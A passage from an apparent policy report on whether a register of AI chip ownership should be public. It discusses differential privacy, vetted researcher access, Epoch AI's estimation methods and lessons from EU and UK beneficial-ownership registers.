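The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and a smaller ε gives more. At ε = 1, no result can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with the owner's chips as without them, so a reader can't be confident that the owner is in the register.

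The standard way to protect a total is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution centered at zero. The noise has a standard deviation of √2 × Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that one owner could change the total. In a count of people, one person changes the total by one, so at ε = 1 the standard deviation is about 1.4, which is negligible for a city of a million. In Country B, one owner can change the total by 600,000, so at the same ε the standard deviation is about 850,000.

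With that much noise, a published total would have a 45% chance of being off by more than half the true value and a 10% chance of being negative. These figures understate the problem because the office would have to choose Δ without looking at the entries. If it set Δ to the largest owner's actual holding, the amount of noise would reveal that holding.

Weaker protection gives better figures:

| What the noise hides | ε | Standard deviation | How much more likely a result can become |
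|---|---|---|---|
| An owner of 600,000 chips | 1 | About 850,000 | 2.7 times |
| An owner of 600,000 chips | 10 | About 85,000 | 22,000 times |
| A difference of 60,000 chips in one owner's holding | 1 | About 85,000 | 2.7 times |
| A single chip | 1 | About 1.4 | 2.7 times |

Setting ε to 10 makes the total usable but provides very little privacy. Hiding a single chip is easy but pointless, since a rival wants to know about hundreds of thousands. The third row is the most sensible compromise. Everyone could tell that Country B had a very large owner but would struggle to tell 600,000 chips from 540,000. The published total would typically be wrong by several per cent, which is tolerable for planning electricity supply but poor for finding 3,000 smuggled chips.

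Repeated publication weakens this protection, because readers can average out the noise. To keep the combined ε at 1 over four quarterly totals, the office could give each an ε of 0.25, but the standard deviation of the noise needed to hide the largest owner would rise to 3.4 million.

Noise works much better for questions in which each owner counts once. If a researcher asked how many owners had more than 10,000 chips, adding or removing one firm would change the answer by at most one. A country with 80 such owners could publish that count with added noise that has a standard deviation of 1.4. Such counts could teach researchers a good deal about small and medium-sized owners, but hardly anything about the few largest.

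### Who decides who gets in

Published figures can protect the largest owners only by being vague, so serious research on those owners would have to happen inside the secure system, and someone would have to decide which researchers get access. The difference between X and TikTok suggests that the owners would be a poor choice to make that decision. Owners might also gain some control by running the secure environment, as the European Commission's rules allow platforms to do when researchers study their data. A chip owner running the environment might be able to see what researchers were looking for, so the body that keeps the register should run it instead.

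A government agency has interests too. If the Bureau of Industry and Security vetted researchers, it would be choosing who could study whether its own export controls worked. A national statistical office would be more neutral, since it has no licensing decisions to defend. Checkers can also have conflicts of interest. All of OpenSAFELY's output checkers are researchers who use the platform, so they understand the work but may be reviewing competitors or colleagues. That matters little when they are checking whether a table identifies a patient, but it could matter more in AI policy, where a checker might have worked for one of the firms in the table.

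Requiring researchers to be independent of the firms they study is difficult. Goanta and Iamnitchi work at universities, and the regulator still found that they had not explained their independence well enough. Many people who understand AI chips have worked for a company that makes, owns or rents them, so a strict rule would exclude much of that expertise. But if the rule is too loose, a firm could pay for a study of its rivals. Requiring researchers to disclose all their funding, as the EU also does, would at least let readers judge their independence. Some company registers also admit journalists who can show a "legitimate interest", and whoever runs a chip register would have to decide whether journalists count as researchers.

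Opinions differ most over foreign researchers. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Weizenbaum Policy Paper 14* says that the Digital Services Act in principle gives access to qualified researchers anywhere, as long as they study risks in the EU. Regulators can take longer over a request if they see a risk to the EU's security. Our Future Health, a British health database, vets the country where researchers and their organisations are based, according to its *The 5 principles that keep our volunteers' data safe*.

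There is more reason for caution with chips. Checks like OpenSAFELY's work well against careless researchers, but a spy could hide data in an innocent-looking result. A site's latitude and longitude, to within about ten metres, take 13 digits. Two seven-digit numbers in a statistical table could encode them, and a checker with ten minutes might not notice. Rounding every figure to two or three digits would make this much harder, and checkers could also read the code that produced the table.

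If only American researchers could study the American register, their finding that it was accurate would do little to reassure China. Treaty members could instead let each country nominate a few researchers, who would submit code to run on the register without seeing its entries. Their studies would be more convincing abroad than any the host government commissioned.

The last dispute is over publishing unwelcome findings. The EU makes researchers promise to publish, and the CTBTO allows publication, but Goanta and Iamnitchi expect that some results will be too sensitive for an ordinary journal. Other scientists also could not check those results without the data. Goanta and Iamnitchi suggest that such work may need new forms of peer review.

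With so few owners, a confidentiality rule can easily suppress the most important finding. Suppose a researcher discovers that Brack has declared 2,000 chips at a site that clearly holds 20,000. The result identifies a single owner, so a checker following OpenSAFELY's rules would reject it. The researcher needs another way to report it, for example to the inspectors, who would have to investigate by a deadline. The register's keeper could also publish a log of every result it had refused, with the reason but without the figures. Outsiders could then see whether refusals were unusually common in studies critical of the government.

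## What would full publication add to what is already known?

Full publication would mainly add information about smaller owners, tenants, beneficial owners and exact chip counts, which are much harder for outsiders to find out. It would add least about the biggest owners and data centres, because outsiders already estimate their chips from company accounts, permits and satellite images.

### How Epoch AI estimates who owns the chips

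Companies rarely publish how many AI chips they have bought, so Epoch AI works from sales. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership figures explains, the researchers first estimate how many chips each chipmaker has sold, using its revenue, average prices and any sales figures it discloses. They then divide the total among buyers. Nvidia's chips take the most work, because they make up most of the world's AI compute and go to many different customers:

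1. Nvidia tells investors what share of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest customers as a group. In the quarter ending January 2026, the top five (Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and Meta) accounted for slightly over 50%.
2. Analysts estimate how much each of them bought. Bloomberg's analysts attributed 19% of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft. Data centres brought in about 88% of that revenue, so Epoch AI puts Microsoft's share of data-centre sales at about 21%.
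3. The researchers compare these shares with each company's capital spending. If Meta's share had stayed at its 2024 level of 11%, Nvidia chips would have taken up a shrinking part of Meta's spending in 2025, just as the company was investing heavily in AI. Epoch AI therefore raised the share to about 13%.
4. A simulation draws each uncertain figure at random from its plausible range, many times over. Epoch AI publishes the middle result and the range that contains 90% of the results.

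Other chips are easier to assign to owners. Epoch AI counts the chips that Google and Amazon design as belonging to those companies, and it attributes all of Huawei's AI chips to Chinese customers as a group.

The ranges are wide compared with most companies' holdings. Epoch AI estimates that Google's own chips were equivalent to almost 4 million H100s at the end of 2025, but the true figure could be from 3.1 million to 4.5 million. That gap of 1.4 million is 70 times Brack Cloud's 20,000 chips.

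In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch AI's data to work out how much ownership remains unexplained. They trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Another 1.12 million belong to Chinese customers, whom the data groups together, and 3.36 million belong to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. That would still be 20 times the lower reading of the cluster threshold in the 2024 US proposal.

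Koopmanschap and Barten call these "chips", but the figures almost certainly count H100-equivalents, so the number of physical chips could be quite different. Epoch AI estimates that Google has around 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 25% of the world's compute, which implies a world total of about 20 million. It also estimates that Chinese customers have just over 5%, which is consistent with 1.12 million out of 20.2 million.

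The unexplained part is also the least reliable. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI found in April 2026 that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category, which inflated that category by around 1 million H100-equivalents. If Koopmanschap and Barten used the data from before that correction, their figure of 3.36 million is about a million too high.

Smuggled chips add more uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. A public register would list each of these chips under the last owner who declared it, not under the smuggler, which would give outside investigators such as C4ADS a place to start.

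### How Epoch AI finds data centres

A search for a data centre usually begins with a news story, a company announcement or an existing database. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database gives an example from Mississippi. The New York Times had reported that Amazon was building there, and the researchers read that some of the sites were in Madison County. They searched satellite images of the county, found a large area of newly cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon data centre in Indiana.

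Cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. The generators usually run on diesel, so the owner normally needs an air-quality permit, and the application may give the generators' capacity, the address, the building plans and the owner's name.

The researchers then estimate how many chips the site holds. They count the cooling units and measure their fans to work out roughly how much heat the site can remove, and therefore how much power its computers can use. At one Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two fans each implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit. The researchers then divide the site's power by the power each chip needs, often guessing the type of chip from what the owner was buying at the time.

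Epoch AI's analysis suggests that its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time. If Epoch estimated from the cooling that Brack had 20,000 H100s, the real number could easily be 15,000 or 25,000, so nobody could tell from a satellite image that 3,000 had gone missing. Amazon's standard data centres, which can hold tens of thousands of chips, are even harder to estimate because they have no obvious cooling fans outside.

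Epoch AI's database of data centers has grown quickly, so the figure Koopmanschap and Barten reported is already out of date. They wrote that Epoch AI had located facilities housing 15% of the 20.2 million chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* records that the database began with 13 sites in the United States. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of global AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The estimate for 3 December is 46%, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%.

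The database now covers 99 data centres. For the largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, anyone can look up the owner (SpaceX's AI business), the power available to its computers (1,246 megawatts) and the estimated computing power (about 1.5 million H100-equivalents). The main gap is in smaller sites. Epoch AI warns that many data centres below 100 megawatts may be missing and could together hold significant compute. Brack's data centre, at a little over 25 megawatts, might well be one of them.

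### Why public sources miss so much

What is publicly known depends heavily on what owners choose to announce. For an earlier survey, *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) assembled a dataset of about 500 systems that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. They ran automated searches that returned more than 20,000 web pages, used a language model to pick out possible supercomputers, and checked these by hand. They included a system if it had at least 1% of the computing power of the world's leading AI supercomputer when it opened. By their estimate, the dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's total capacity.

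The gaps in the dataset were uneven. Pilz and colleagues compared it with public estimates of each company's chips and concluded that it covered 43% for Meta, 20% for Microsoft, 10% for Amazon's cloud division and none for Apple. It included at least a fifth of all H100s but less than 4% of Google's TPUs. They decided not to compare individual companies, since a company could look small merely because it disclosed little.

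Pilz and colleagues suggest several reasons. Companies may not want competitors to know how much compute they have. Large cloud companies have some reason to publicise their biggest systems but little reason to mention the rest. Nvidia and AMD benefit when customers announce large purchases, whereas Google mostly used its TPUs itself and had fewer buyers to attract. The searches also worked less well for announcements in languages other than English and Chinese.

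Chinese owners also had reason to stay silent because announcements of Chinese supercomputers had often led to US sanctions. In 2022, China stopped submitting systems to the Top500, the best-known ranking of supercomputers. Owners of smuggled chips had an even stronger reason to conceal them.

Pilz and colleagues withheld their method for finding Chinese systems, and any details that would identify those systems, because Chinese websites cited in earlier public reports had later been censored or replaced with malware. The public version of the dataset, which Epoch AI maintains, omits the names of Chinese systems and rounds their figures to one significant figure. Trusted researchers can request the full version. If the same rounding applied to Brack's data centre, 17,000 chips and 20,000 chips would both appear as 20,000.

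Epoch AI combines public release with a form of vetted access because it could lose sources if it published everything. A compulsory register would not depend on voluntary announcements in the same way. But a government that expected sanctions if its data became public might refuse to join, or might leave chips out of its declaration.

### What a public register would newly reveal

| Fact | What outsiders can learn now | What a public register would add |
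|---|---|---|
| Largest owners' holdings | Estimates, with wide ranges | Exact counts, but probably the same ranking |
| Largest data centres | Location, owner and estimated computing power of many | Little, unless it included addresses |
| Countries' shares of compute | Estimates from customs and production data | Mostly confirmation |
| Smaller owners | Some names, few holdings | Names and counts |
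| Tenants | Estimates for five leading AI developers | Who rents which chips |
| Beneficial owners | Occasional announcements of deals | Who controls each legal owner |
| Individual chips | Almost nothing | Serial numbers and changes of owner |

For the largest owners, a register would mainly replace estimates with exact figures. Epoch AI calculates that the five largest US owners' share of the world's compute rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, so good estimates for a few companies now cover more of the total. National shares are also fairly well known. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that about 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

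These figures mostly don't list smaller owners separately. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says the "Other" category includes dozens of newer cloud companies, firms that buy chips for their own use, research laboratories, and projects backed by governments outside the US. One of the cloud companies, CoreWeave, probably owned more compute than xAI at the end of 2025.

The other large gap is who uses each data centre. Epoch AI often cannot tell, because AI developers and cloud companies keep many of their arrangements secret. Its estimates of each developer's total compute use are also rough. For the end of 2025, it puts Google DeepMind's compute at 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents and OpenAI's at 1.3 million to 2.2 million, so either could have had more than the other.

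A register might still not settle that comparison. OpenAI would appear in the tenant field, but Google DeepMind is part of Google, which also uses its chips for search, advertising and cloud customers. Unless owners had to record how they divided chips among their departments, the entries would list only "Google". Full publication would therefore reveal more about companies that rent their chips than about rivals that own them.

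Information about beneficial ownership would be almost entirely new. Epoch AI assigns ownership informally, according to which company seems to control the chips, and says that outside investors may jointly own some of the compute it attributes to AI companies. Without a beneficial-owner field, readers of a public register might count several companies with the same owner, each set up for a single purchase, as independent owners and conclude that the market is less concentrated than it is.

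The register could also be more current. Epoch AI usually counts a chip when the chipmaker records the sale, which may be on delivery to a server manufacturer. Weeks or months can pass before the final owner installs the chip. Jones's register would record each change of ownership within about seven days.

Some of this information is already for sale. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells its own data-centre model to companies. A public register would help journalists, academics and small governments more than firms that can afford such services.

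### Jones's case for publicity

Jones expects publication to make dangerous uses harder to hide, help research and build trust. It would also mean that the register's keeper did not have to keep the data secret.

The argument about hiding is strongest where outsiders can check an entry against something visible, such as a site's cooling equipment. Omissions would also be easier to catch in a public register than in a closed one, because a neighbour, a former employee or an engineer at the power company could look up a building and find it missing.

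For that to work, readers need to know which building an entry refers to. Jones's basic register has no addresses. Its entry for Brack's chips would name Tarn Leasing as the owner and Pellam AI as the tenant, but someone standing outside 14 Canal Road would not know to look up either company. Withholding more location detail would therefore reduce how much the public could help find missing sites.

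Publication would help least with small clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which software that classifies satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Below that size, the cooling equipment looks like that of hospitals and supermarkets. They cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, enough to power about 100 H100s. Volunteers could plausibly check most of the larger sites against a register, but they would have little chance of checking the smaller ones.

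There is good evidence that full publication would allow more research. Koopmanschap and Barten could estimate how many chips a hidden cluster might contain because Epoch AI's ownership data is free to download and reuse. They did not have to apply for access, explain why they needed the data or submit their results to a checker. By contrast, European regulators had approved no applications for platform data almost a year after opening their system. With a public register, researchers could also check one another's work, which is difficult when each needs separate permission to see the data.

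Some studies would not need the full entries, however. Pilz and colleagues found that companies' share of AI supercomputing power rose from under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, but they had located only a small part of the world's systems. Published totals for companies and for public bodies would have shown this shift better. They also suggest that governments require companies to report their computing power so that officials can see how much a country has, and state-only access would be enough for that.

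Trust is harder to assess, and Jones offers no evidence that publication would increase it. People might trust a government more if they could check its claims, or less if they found many errors. A reader who saw 20,000 chips listed at a building with room for 2,000 might suspect fraud when a clerk had added a zero by mistake. Company ownership registers that governments opened to the public provide a better test of this than argument alone.

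A register published in full would have no confidential copy for spies to steal. If the keeper withheld the addresses of secure sites, it would still have to guard a smaller secret file containing the entries spies most wanted. Either way, it would have to stop intruders from altering the public entries, though readers could compare each new version with copies they had saved. Publication could also do the same harm as a theft, because it would show everyone whatever a thief could learn about a data centre's weak points or a company's plans.

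### Nuclear reactors and internet addresses

Jones gives two examples of sensitive information that is already public. One is the Power Reactor Information System, in which the IAEA lists the world's nuclear power reactors with their locations, types, capacities and operators. The argument is that if governments can publish where reactors are, they can surely publish who owns computer chips.

A nuclear power reactor is more like a data centre than a chip. It is large, stays in one place and connects to the electricity grid, so it would be very difficult to hide. Only a little over 400 are operating worldwide. The largest AI data centres have much in common with them. Colossus 2, for example, can draw more power than a typical large reactor produces, and Epoch AI has already put it on a public map.

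In nuclear safeguards, chips are more like nuclear material than reactors, because inspectors have to count the material and a cheater would divert it. The reactor list omits how much uranium or plutonium each site holds, which governments report to the IAEA confidentially. It also leaves out who buys a reactor's electricity, so it has no equivalent of the tenant field. The list is a good precedent for publishing a list of large data centres, but a poor one for publishing every entry in a chip register.

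Jones's other example is the public record of internet addresses, the numbers that computers use to find one another. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority allocates large blocks of addresses to regional bodies, which pass smaller ranges to internet providers and other organisations. The records show that the US Defense Department holds several blocks of about 16.8 million addresses each. Jones argues that this reveals where military equipment connects to the internet.

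An internet address register shows who holds a block of addresses, but not how many machines use it, what they do or which building they are in. Some addresses go unused for years, while thousands of people may share another. The listed holder may be an internet provider whose customers use the addresses, and usually only the provider can tell who had a given address on a given day. An equivalent chip register would show that Brack had a supply of chips, but not how many were running, where they were or that Pellam was renting them.

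Organisations also have a reason to keep address records accurate. If two networks claimed the same addresses, traffic meant for one could go to the other, so each needs everyone else to know which addresses it holds. But a chip works just as well if its owner never registers it. Jones's deposit would give owners a reason to keep their entries correct, but the authorities would have to enforce it, and an owner with something to hide might willingly lose 5% of a chip's price.

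## What happened when company ownership registers were opened to everyone?

Opening company ownership registers to everyone helped journalists find hidden owners and exposed many errors. In the European Union, public access lasted about three years before the EU's highest court ruled that it intruded too far on owners' privacy. These registers list companies' beneficial owners, usually anyone who holds at least 25% of the shares or votes. They are the closest test of a public compute register because governments have tried several levels of access to much the same records.

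### How the EU opened its registers

A 2015 directive required every EU country to keep a register of beneficial owners. Authorities could read all of it, and banks, notaries and lawyers could use it to check their customers. Anyone else had to show a "legitimate interest", which the directive did not define. Open Ownership's *Striking a balance* describes the resulting systems as ineffective because journalists and campaigners either could not get access or could not make good use of the data.

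A second directive, in 2018, dropped the condition, so that anyone could see an owner's name, month and year of birth, nationality and country of residence, and the size and nature of the holding. According to the directive, as quoted in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *WM v Luxembourg Business Registers* (2022), public access would let journalists and campaigners examine the data, make owners consider their reputations, and help foreign authorities get information faster. Countries had until January 2020 to comply, according to OCCRP's *The EU Ruling on Ownership Transparency and What It Means for Journalists*.

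Two requests for secrecy in Luxembourg led to the end of this arrangement. A company director known as WM asked the register to hide an entry, saying that publicity could lead to kidnapping during frequent work trips to unstable countries. The register refused because it did not consider the circumstances exceptional. A company called Sovim objected more broadly, arguing that nobody had shown how letting everyone read the register would prevent money laundering. Luxembourg's district court referred both cases to the EU court.

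### Why the Court ended public access

The Court ruled on 22 November 2022 that the 2018 rule was invalid. EU law protects privacy and personal data as fundamental rights, and a measure that limits them has to be proportionate. The Court of Justice of the European Union set out three conditions:

1. The measure must help to achieve a legitimate aim.
2. It must be strictly necessary, which means that no less intrusive measure could reasonably achieve the aim as effectively.
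3. The aim must be important enough to justify the harm to people's rights.

Public access met the first condition. The Court accepted that preventing money laundering could justify even serious intrusions, and that publicity would discourage it.

The second condition was the main obstacle, because the old legitimate-interest test was less intrusive. The European Commission said it had considered a common definition of "legitimate interest" but feared that officials would still apply it arbitrarily. The Court replied that the difficulty of defining the term did not justify giving everyone access. It said that journalists and campaign groups working on money laundering had a legitimate interest, as did people who might do business with a company.

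Public access also failed the third condition. Readers could use the entries to build a profile of an owner's wealth, including the countries and industries they had invested in. They could also copy the data and pass it on, leaving the owner little chance of stopping misuse. The Court considered fighting money laundering mainly a job for authorities and banks, so it did not think the extra benefit of public access made up for the extra intrusion. It also objected that the directive let countries publish further personal details but did not specify which ones.

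The Court never decided whether WM was really in danger, since it had already struck down the rule.

The Court's view of necessity was open to dispute. Advocate General Pitruzzella, who advised the Court on the case, thought that dropping the legitimate-interest test was strictly necessary, according to Agence Europe's *Court of Justice Advocate General validates EU law on public access*. In Comsure's *The European Court of Justice strikes down public access to beneficial ownership*, a researcher points out that the Court did not consider in its judgment how the public helps to find errors, though the researcher did not expect this to change the result. The omission is still relevant to the second condition, because a few hundred approved readers may find fewer false entries than millions of people could.

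### Access for those with a "legitimate interest"

At first, many journalists and campaigners could not get the data after the ruling, although the Court had assumed they still could. At least eight countries suspended public access straight after the ruling, and journalists lost access too, according to Transparency International EU's *Public Access to Beneficial Ownership Registers in the European Union* (2026). Luxembourg also shut out professionals who were legally required to check for money laundering, because they had been using the public website, according to the law firm Elvinger Hoss. Journalists in Malta had to wait until April 2026 to regain access without asking permission each time (The Daphne Caruana Galizia Foundation's *Transparency win* (2026)).

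The campaign group Transparency International tested the new systems in 2025 by requesting data in 14 countries. Transparency International's *Countdown to new EU beneficial ownership rules* describes very uneven results:

| Country | Result |
|---|---|
| Sweden | Immediate access |
| Belgium | Answer in under a week |
| France, Austria | Access after about 20 days |
| Spain | Access after about six months, for the group's Spanish branch |
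| Hungary | Refusal after four months |
| Ireland | Refusal |
| Germany | No answer months after a request in March 2025 |

Ireland would consider requests only about companies with links to convicted people or with assets in high-risk countries. Most online systems required an electronic identity card from an EU country, which excluded applicants from elsewhere. Fees ranged from nothing to the €200 that Finland charged for general access. Transparency International had campaigned for public registers, so it had an interest in finding problems, but it describes the forms, fees and delays in enough detail for others to check.

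Most of the countries also made applicants name the company they wanted to look up, which seriously limits anyone trying to trace a hidden owner. In the invented compute register, a journalist who suspected Ruth Amsel of buying up AI chips would have to know about Tarn Leasing before asking who controlled it. If the journalist could search the whole register by person, Amsel's name would be enough to find the company.

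Directive 2024/1640 is meant to fix many of these problems. Journalists, campaigners and academics who work on money laundering no longer have to prove their interest case by case, and can search the registers directly once approved. Officials must decide on an application within 12 working days, and other EU countries must recognise an approval. Approved users can also see past owners, which none of the countries in the 2025 test allowed.

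EU member states had to put these access rules into national law by 10 July 2026, but 18 of the 27 had not reported full compliance. The European Commission sent them formal letters in September, giving them two months to respond. *Two months on* (Abbott Pugh, 2026) found that only Austria had a new system working by the end of that period. Greece had passed a law but not started the service. Germany, Poland and the Netherlands had bills in parliament, and eleven countries had taken no visible step. Some of the 18, such as France and Luxembourg, already offered a form of legitimate-interest access.

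Meanwhile, countries that had kept their registers open are preparing to close them. Sokolova and Nikolov (2026) reported for the news site Mediapool that Bulgaria plans to end free access by 17 December 2027. Estonia still lets anyone search by company or by person. Teige (2026) reports in *Estonia Misses EU Deadline on Company Ownership* that under the planned rules, owners could learn that a journalist had looked them up, though not which one. In a chip register, such a warning could give a smuggler time to move the hardware.

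### Britain's public register and its errors

The United Kingdom has kept its register open. Companies have had to record the people who control them since 2016, and anyone can search the entries for free on the website of Companies House, the national company registry. In January 2023 the government confirmed that it considered the register lawful despite the EU ruling, according to Macfarlanes' *Transparency versus privacy*. By 2018 people were accessing Companies House data about two billion times a year, though that figure covers all company records, not just those on owners.

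Publication exposed how poor some of the data was. In 2018 the campaign group Global Witness and volunteer data scientists searched the whole register for implausible entries. They found more than 4,000 beneficial owners listed as under two years old, including one who had not yet been born. Five people were listed as controlling more than 6,000 companies between them. Nobody could have run these checks if entries had been available only one company at a time.

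Finding the errors did not get them corrected, because Companies House had little power to question what companies filed until March 2024. For years it published information that it knew might be wrong. It has since removed nearly 1,000 fraudulent companies that copied the names of restaurants, according to Companies House's *Making identity verification simple, secure and trusted*. It has also taken 151,000 company addresses off the register to protect people from identity theft, according to Credit Connect's *Report highlights Companies House register reform progress*.

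Since 18 November 2025, directors and controlling owners have also had to prove who they are. According to Hillier Hopkins' *Has Companies House ID verification worked?*, 6 to 7 million people had to do so within a year. Nearly 4 million had done so by the time of the report that Credit Connect covers.

Companies House sent 983,000 letters about non-compliance between November 2025 and May 2026, or about one for every six companies, according to a freedom of information response cited in *Fixing Companies House's identity crisis demands strong enforcement*, by the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption. By May, 183,000 controlling shareholders had missed the requirement to verify their identity. These figures measure late compliance rather than false entries, since an owner who has not shown a passport may still be the true owner. Someone with a valid passport can also pass the identity check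 while posing as the owner on another person's behalf.

A compute register would be easier to clean up than Britain's company register. Britain has 5.5 million companies, whereas a few thousand owners probably hold nearly all the world's AI chips, so officials could check each large owner individually. Inspectors could also visit a data centre and count the chips, which they cannot do with a shareholding. Still, Britain's experience suggests that publishing a register is not enough to keep it accurate. If a reader noticed that a company had declared 2,000 chips at a site with room for 20,000, someone would still need the power to make the company correct the entry.

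### America's closed register

The United States kept its register closed to journalists and the public. Under the Corporate Transparency Act, companies had to start reporting their beneficial owners to the Treasury in January 2024. Law-enforcement and security agencies could use the data, as could banks with their customers' consent. Anyone who disclosed it without permission risked up to five years in prison.

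That answered the privacy objection that later succeeded in the EU, but it did not save the register. Small-business groups sued, arguing that Congress had no power to demand the information. In March 2025, about 15 months after the register began, the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States, saying it wanted to reduce the burden on small firms. The exemption covered more than 99% of the roughly 32 million companies that officials had expected to report.

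Because the register was closed to the public, outsiders also could not check its entries as Global Witness had checked Britain's, and few people outside government had used it enough to defend it. A compute register that covered only large holdings would avoid the argument over paperwork. For example, the 2024 US proposal on computing clusters would have required reports from at most 15 companies.

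### Evidence that publicity made a difference

Open registers have led to important discoveries. In 2018, Transparency International's Czech branch used Slovakia's public register to identify the Czech prime minister as the sole beneficiary of a major agricultural company. Campaigners could look up the owner themselves, whereas the Panama Papers exposed many politicians' hidden companies in 2016 only because someone leaked the files.

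In Luxembourg, journalists on a project called OpenLux copied the country's whole register so that they could search it by a person's name, which the official website did not allow. They connected companies there to people suspected of corruption, organised crime and tax offences. Discoveries like these show that outsiders can find suspicious connections in open data, but nobody knows how many cases the same journalists would have uncovered if access had been limited to people with a legitimate interest.

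Some companies also seem to have avoided the publicity. In 2020, the year after Luxembourg opened its ownership register, more companies left the country's company register than joined it, for the first time. Transparency International EU treats this as a sign of how secretive the financial sector had been. But 2020 was also the first year of the pandemic, and some owners may have closed companies they no longer needed. Without a comparison to a similar country that kept its ownership register closed, it is hard to say how many companies left to keep their owners anonymous.

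Scottish limited partnerships, a type of firm that money launderers had often used, had to start naming their controllers in June 2017. Global Witness found that new registrations in the last quarter of that year were 80% below their peak at the end of 2015. But the peak came 18 months before the new rule, so part of the fall must have had other causes, such as newspaper reports about the firms' role in money laundering.

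In 2022 the UK government announced a public register of the people behind foreign companies that own land in the UK. Matthew Collin, Florian Hollenbach and David Szakonyi found that property purchases by companies from tax havens fell substantially after the announcement, relative to purchases by other foreign companies. However, the announcement came just after Russia invaded Ukraine, and fear of sanctions may also have deterred buyers who relied on tax havens.

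The same three researchers had earlier studied a confidential reporting system in the United States. Since 2016 the Treasury had collected the names of people who used companies to buy expensive homes in certain cities without a mortgage. The researchers found little sign that such purchases fell. The two studies suggest that publicity discourages hidden ownership more than confidential reporting does, but the British register also had tougher penalties, which could explain some of the difference.

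An open compute register might therefore discourage some secret purchases of AI chips, but it might also encourage secretive owners to put their chips in countries that had not joined it.

### Who can claim personal privacy?

Personal privacy is a much weaker objection when the owner is a company. The clearest authority is Schecke, a 2010 case about farm subsidies. EU countries had to publish every recipient's name and the exact amount received. Two recipients in Germany objected that subsidies made up 30% to 70% of recipients' income, so publication revealed roughly what they earned.

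The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that naming every individual who received aid was disproportionate, because the rules took no account of how much aid a person received, how often or for how long. It found that publishing companies' names was lawful. A company could claim the right to personal data protection only if its official name identified a person. Even then, publication was proportionate, because companies already have to disclose more about themselves than individuals do, and officials could not reasonably check whether each company's name identified someone.

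By this reasoning, the companies in the invented entry (Tarn Leasing, Brack Cloud and Pellam AI) would have little basis for a personal-privacy claim, even if Tarn were named Ruth Amsel Leasing. They could still claim commercial secrecy. Amsel herself would have a strong privacy claim if the register named her as beneficial owner, and so would a sole trader who owned chips without a company.

Her case would be stronger than WM's because a compute register reveals what the company owns. Transparency International EU considers the kidnapping argument overstated for beneficial-ownership registers because they don't reveal a person's net worth or what a company owns, and because owners can usually give a business address. With a compute register, anyone could multiply Tarn's 20,000 chips by a price of $30,000 each and conclude that Amsel controlled $600 million of hardware. That would overstate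 her wealth if Tarn had borrowed to buy the chips, but a kidnapper might not know about the loan.

Transparency International EU also says there is no evidence that publishing ownership data leads to privacy problems. Such harm would be hard to detect, since victims of fraud or extortion rarely learn how the criminal chose them. The Court did not need proof of harm, because it treats disclosure itself as an intrusion.

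Citizens had a reason to see who received farm subsidies because the money was public, but most AI chips are bought privately. In the 2022 ruling, the Court said that the EU's principle of transparency mainly concerns public bodies, so it could not by itself justify exposing private owners. A law that published chip owners' names would therefore need a further aim, such as public safety or national security. Access Info (2022), a group that campaigns for open government, called the Court's view of transparency one of the most damaging parts of the ruling.

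National security is one such aim. *The Role of Beneficial Ownership Transparency in the Hard Power Era*, from the British security think tank RUSI, argues that ownership transparency should become a national security capability. But even with a more important aim, publication would still have to meet the Court's second condition. Publishing Amsel's name would not be strictly necessary if governments and approved researchers could find dangerous owners in a closed register. Supporters of publication would have to show that the wider public catches cases that approved readers miss. The error checks in Britain are some evidence for this, though most did not depend on the public knowing any particular person's name.

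Other legal systems set different limits on public access, as the British register shows. But an international register with EU members would probably have to meet the EU's test or let those members publish less than the others.

### Leaving out small owners

The EU's response to Schecke suggests two ways to protect individuals. The first was to leave out their names. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 410/2011* (2011), governments named only companies and associations. Later rules allowed individuals to be named again, but only if they received more than a set amount. A European Union (2026) regulation now forbids governments to name anyone who received €1,250 or less in a year.

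Withholding the names of small recipients protects many people. Fewer than half of those who received direct payments in 2021 got less than €1,250, down from about 60% a decade earlier, according to the European Commission (2023). Governments had argued in Schecke that a threshold for naming recipients would mislead taxpayers into thinking that only big farms received aid. The Court suggested that they could name the large recipients and publish separate information about the small ones.

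A threshold would work even better for AI chips, because ownership is more concentrated. Suppose that in Country B two firms together own 900,000 H100-equivalents, six others own 10,000 each, and 4,000 small owners, such as sole traders, university groups and hobbyists, own five each. A register that named only owners of 1,000 or more would leave out all the small owners but still name the owners of 98% of the country's 980,000 H100-equivalents. The government could publish the other 20,000 as a single total.

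The threshold should apply to all the chips a beneficial owner controls, or it would be easy to avoid. Amsel could split her 20,000 chips among 25 companies with 800 each, and none would reach the 1,000-chip threshold. The body that keeps the register would have to add up each owner's holdings before deciding which to publish, so it would need her name even if the public never saw it.

### Withholding some of the fields

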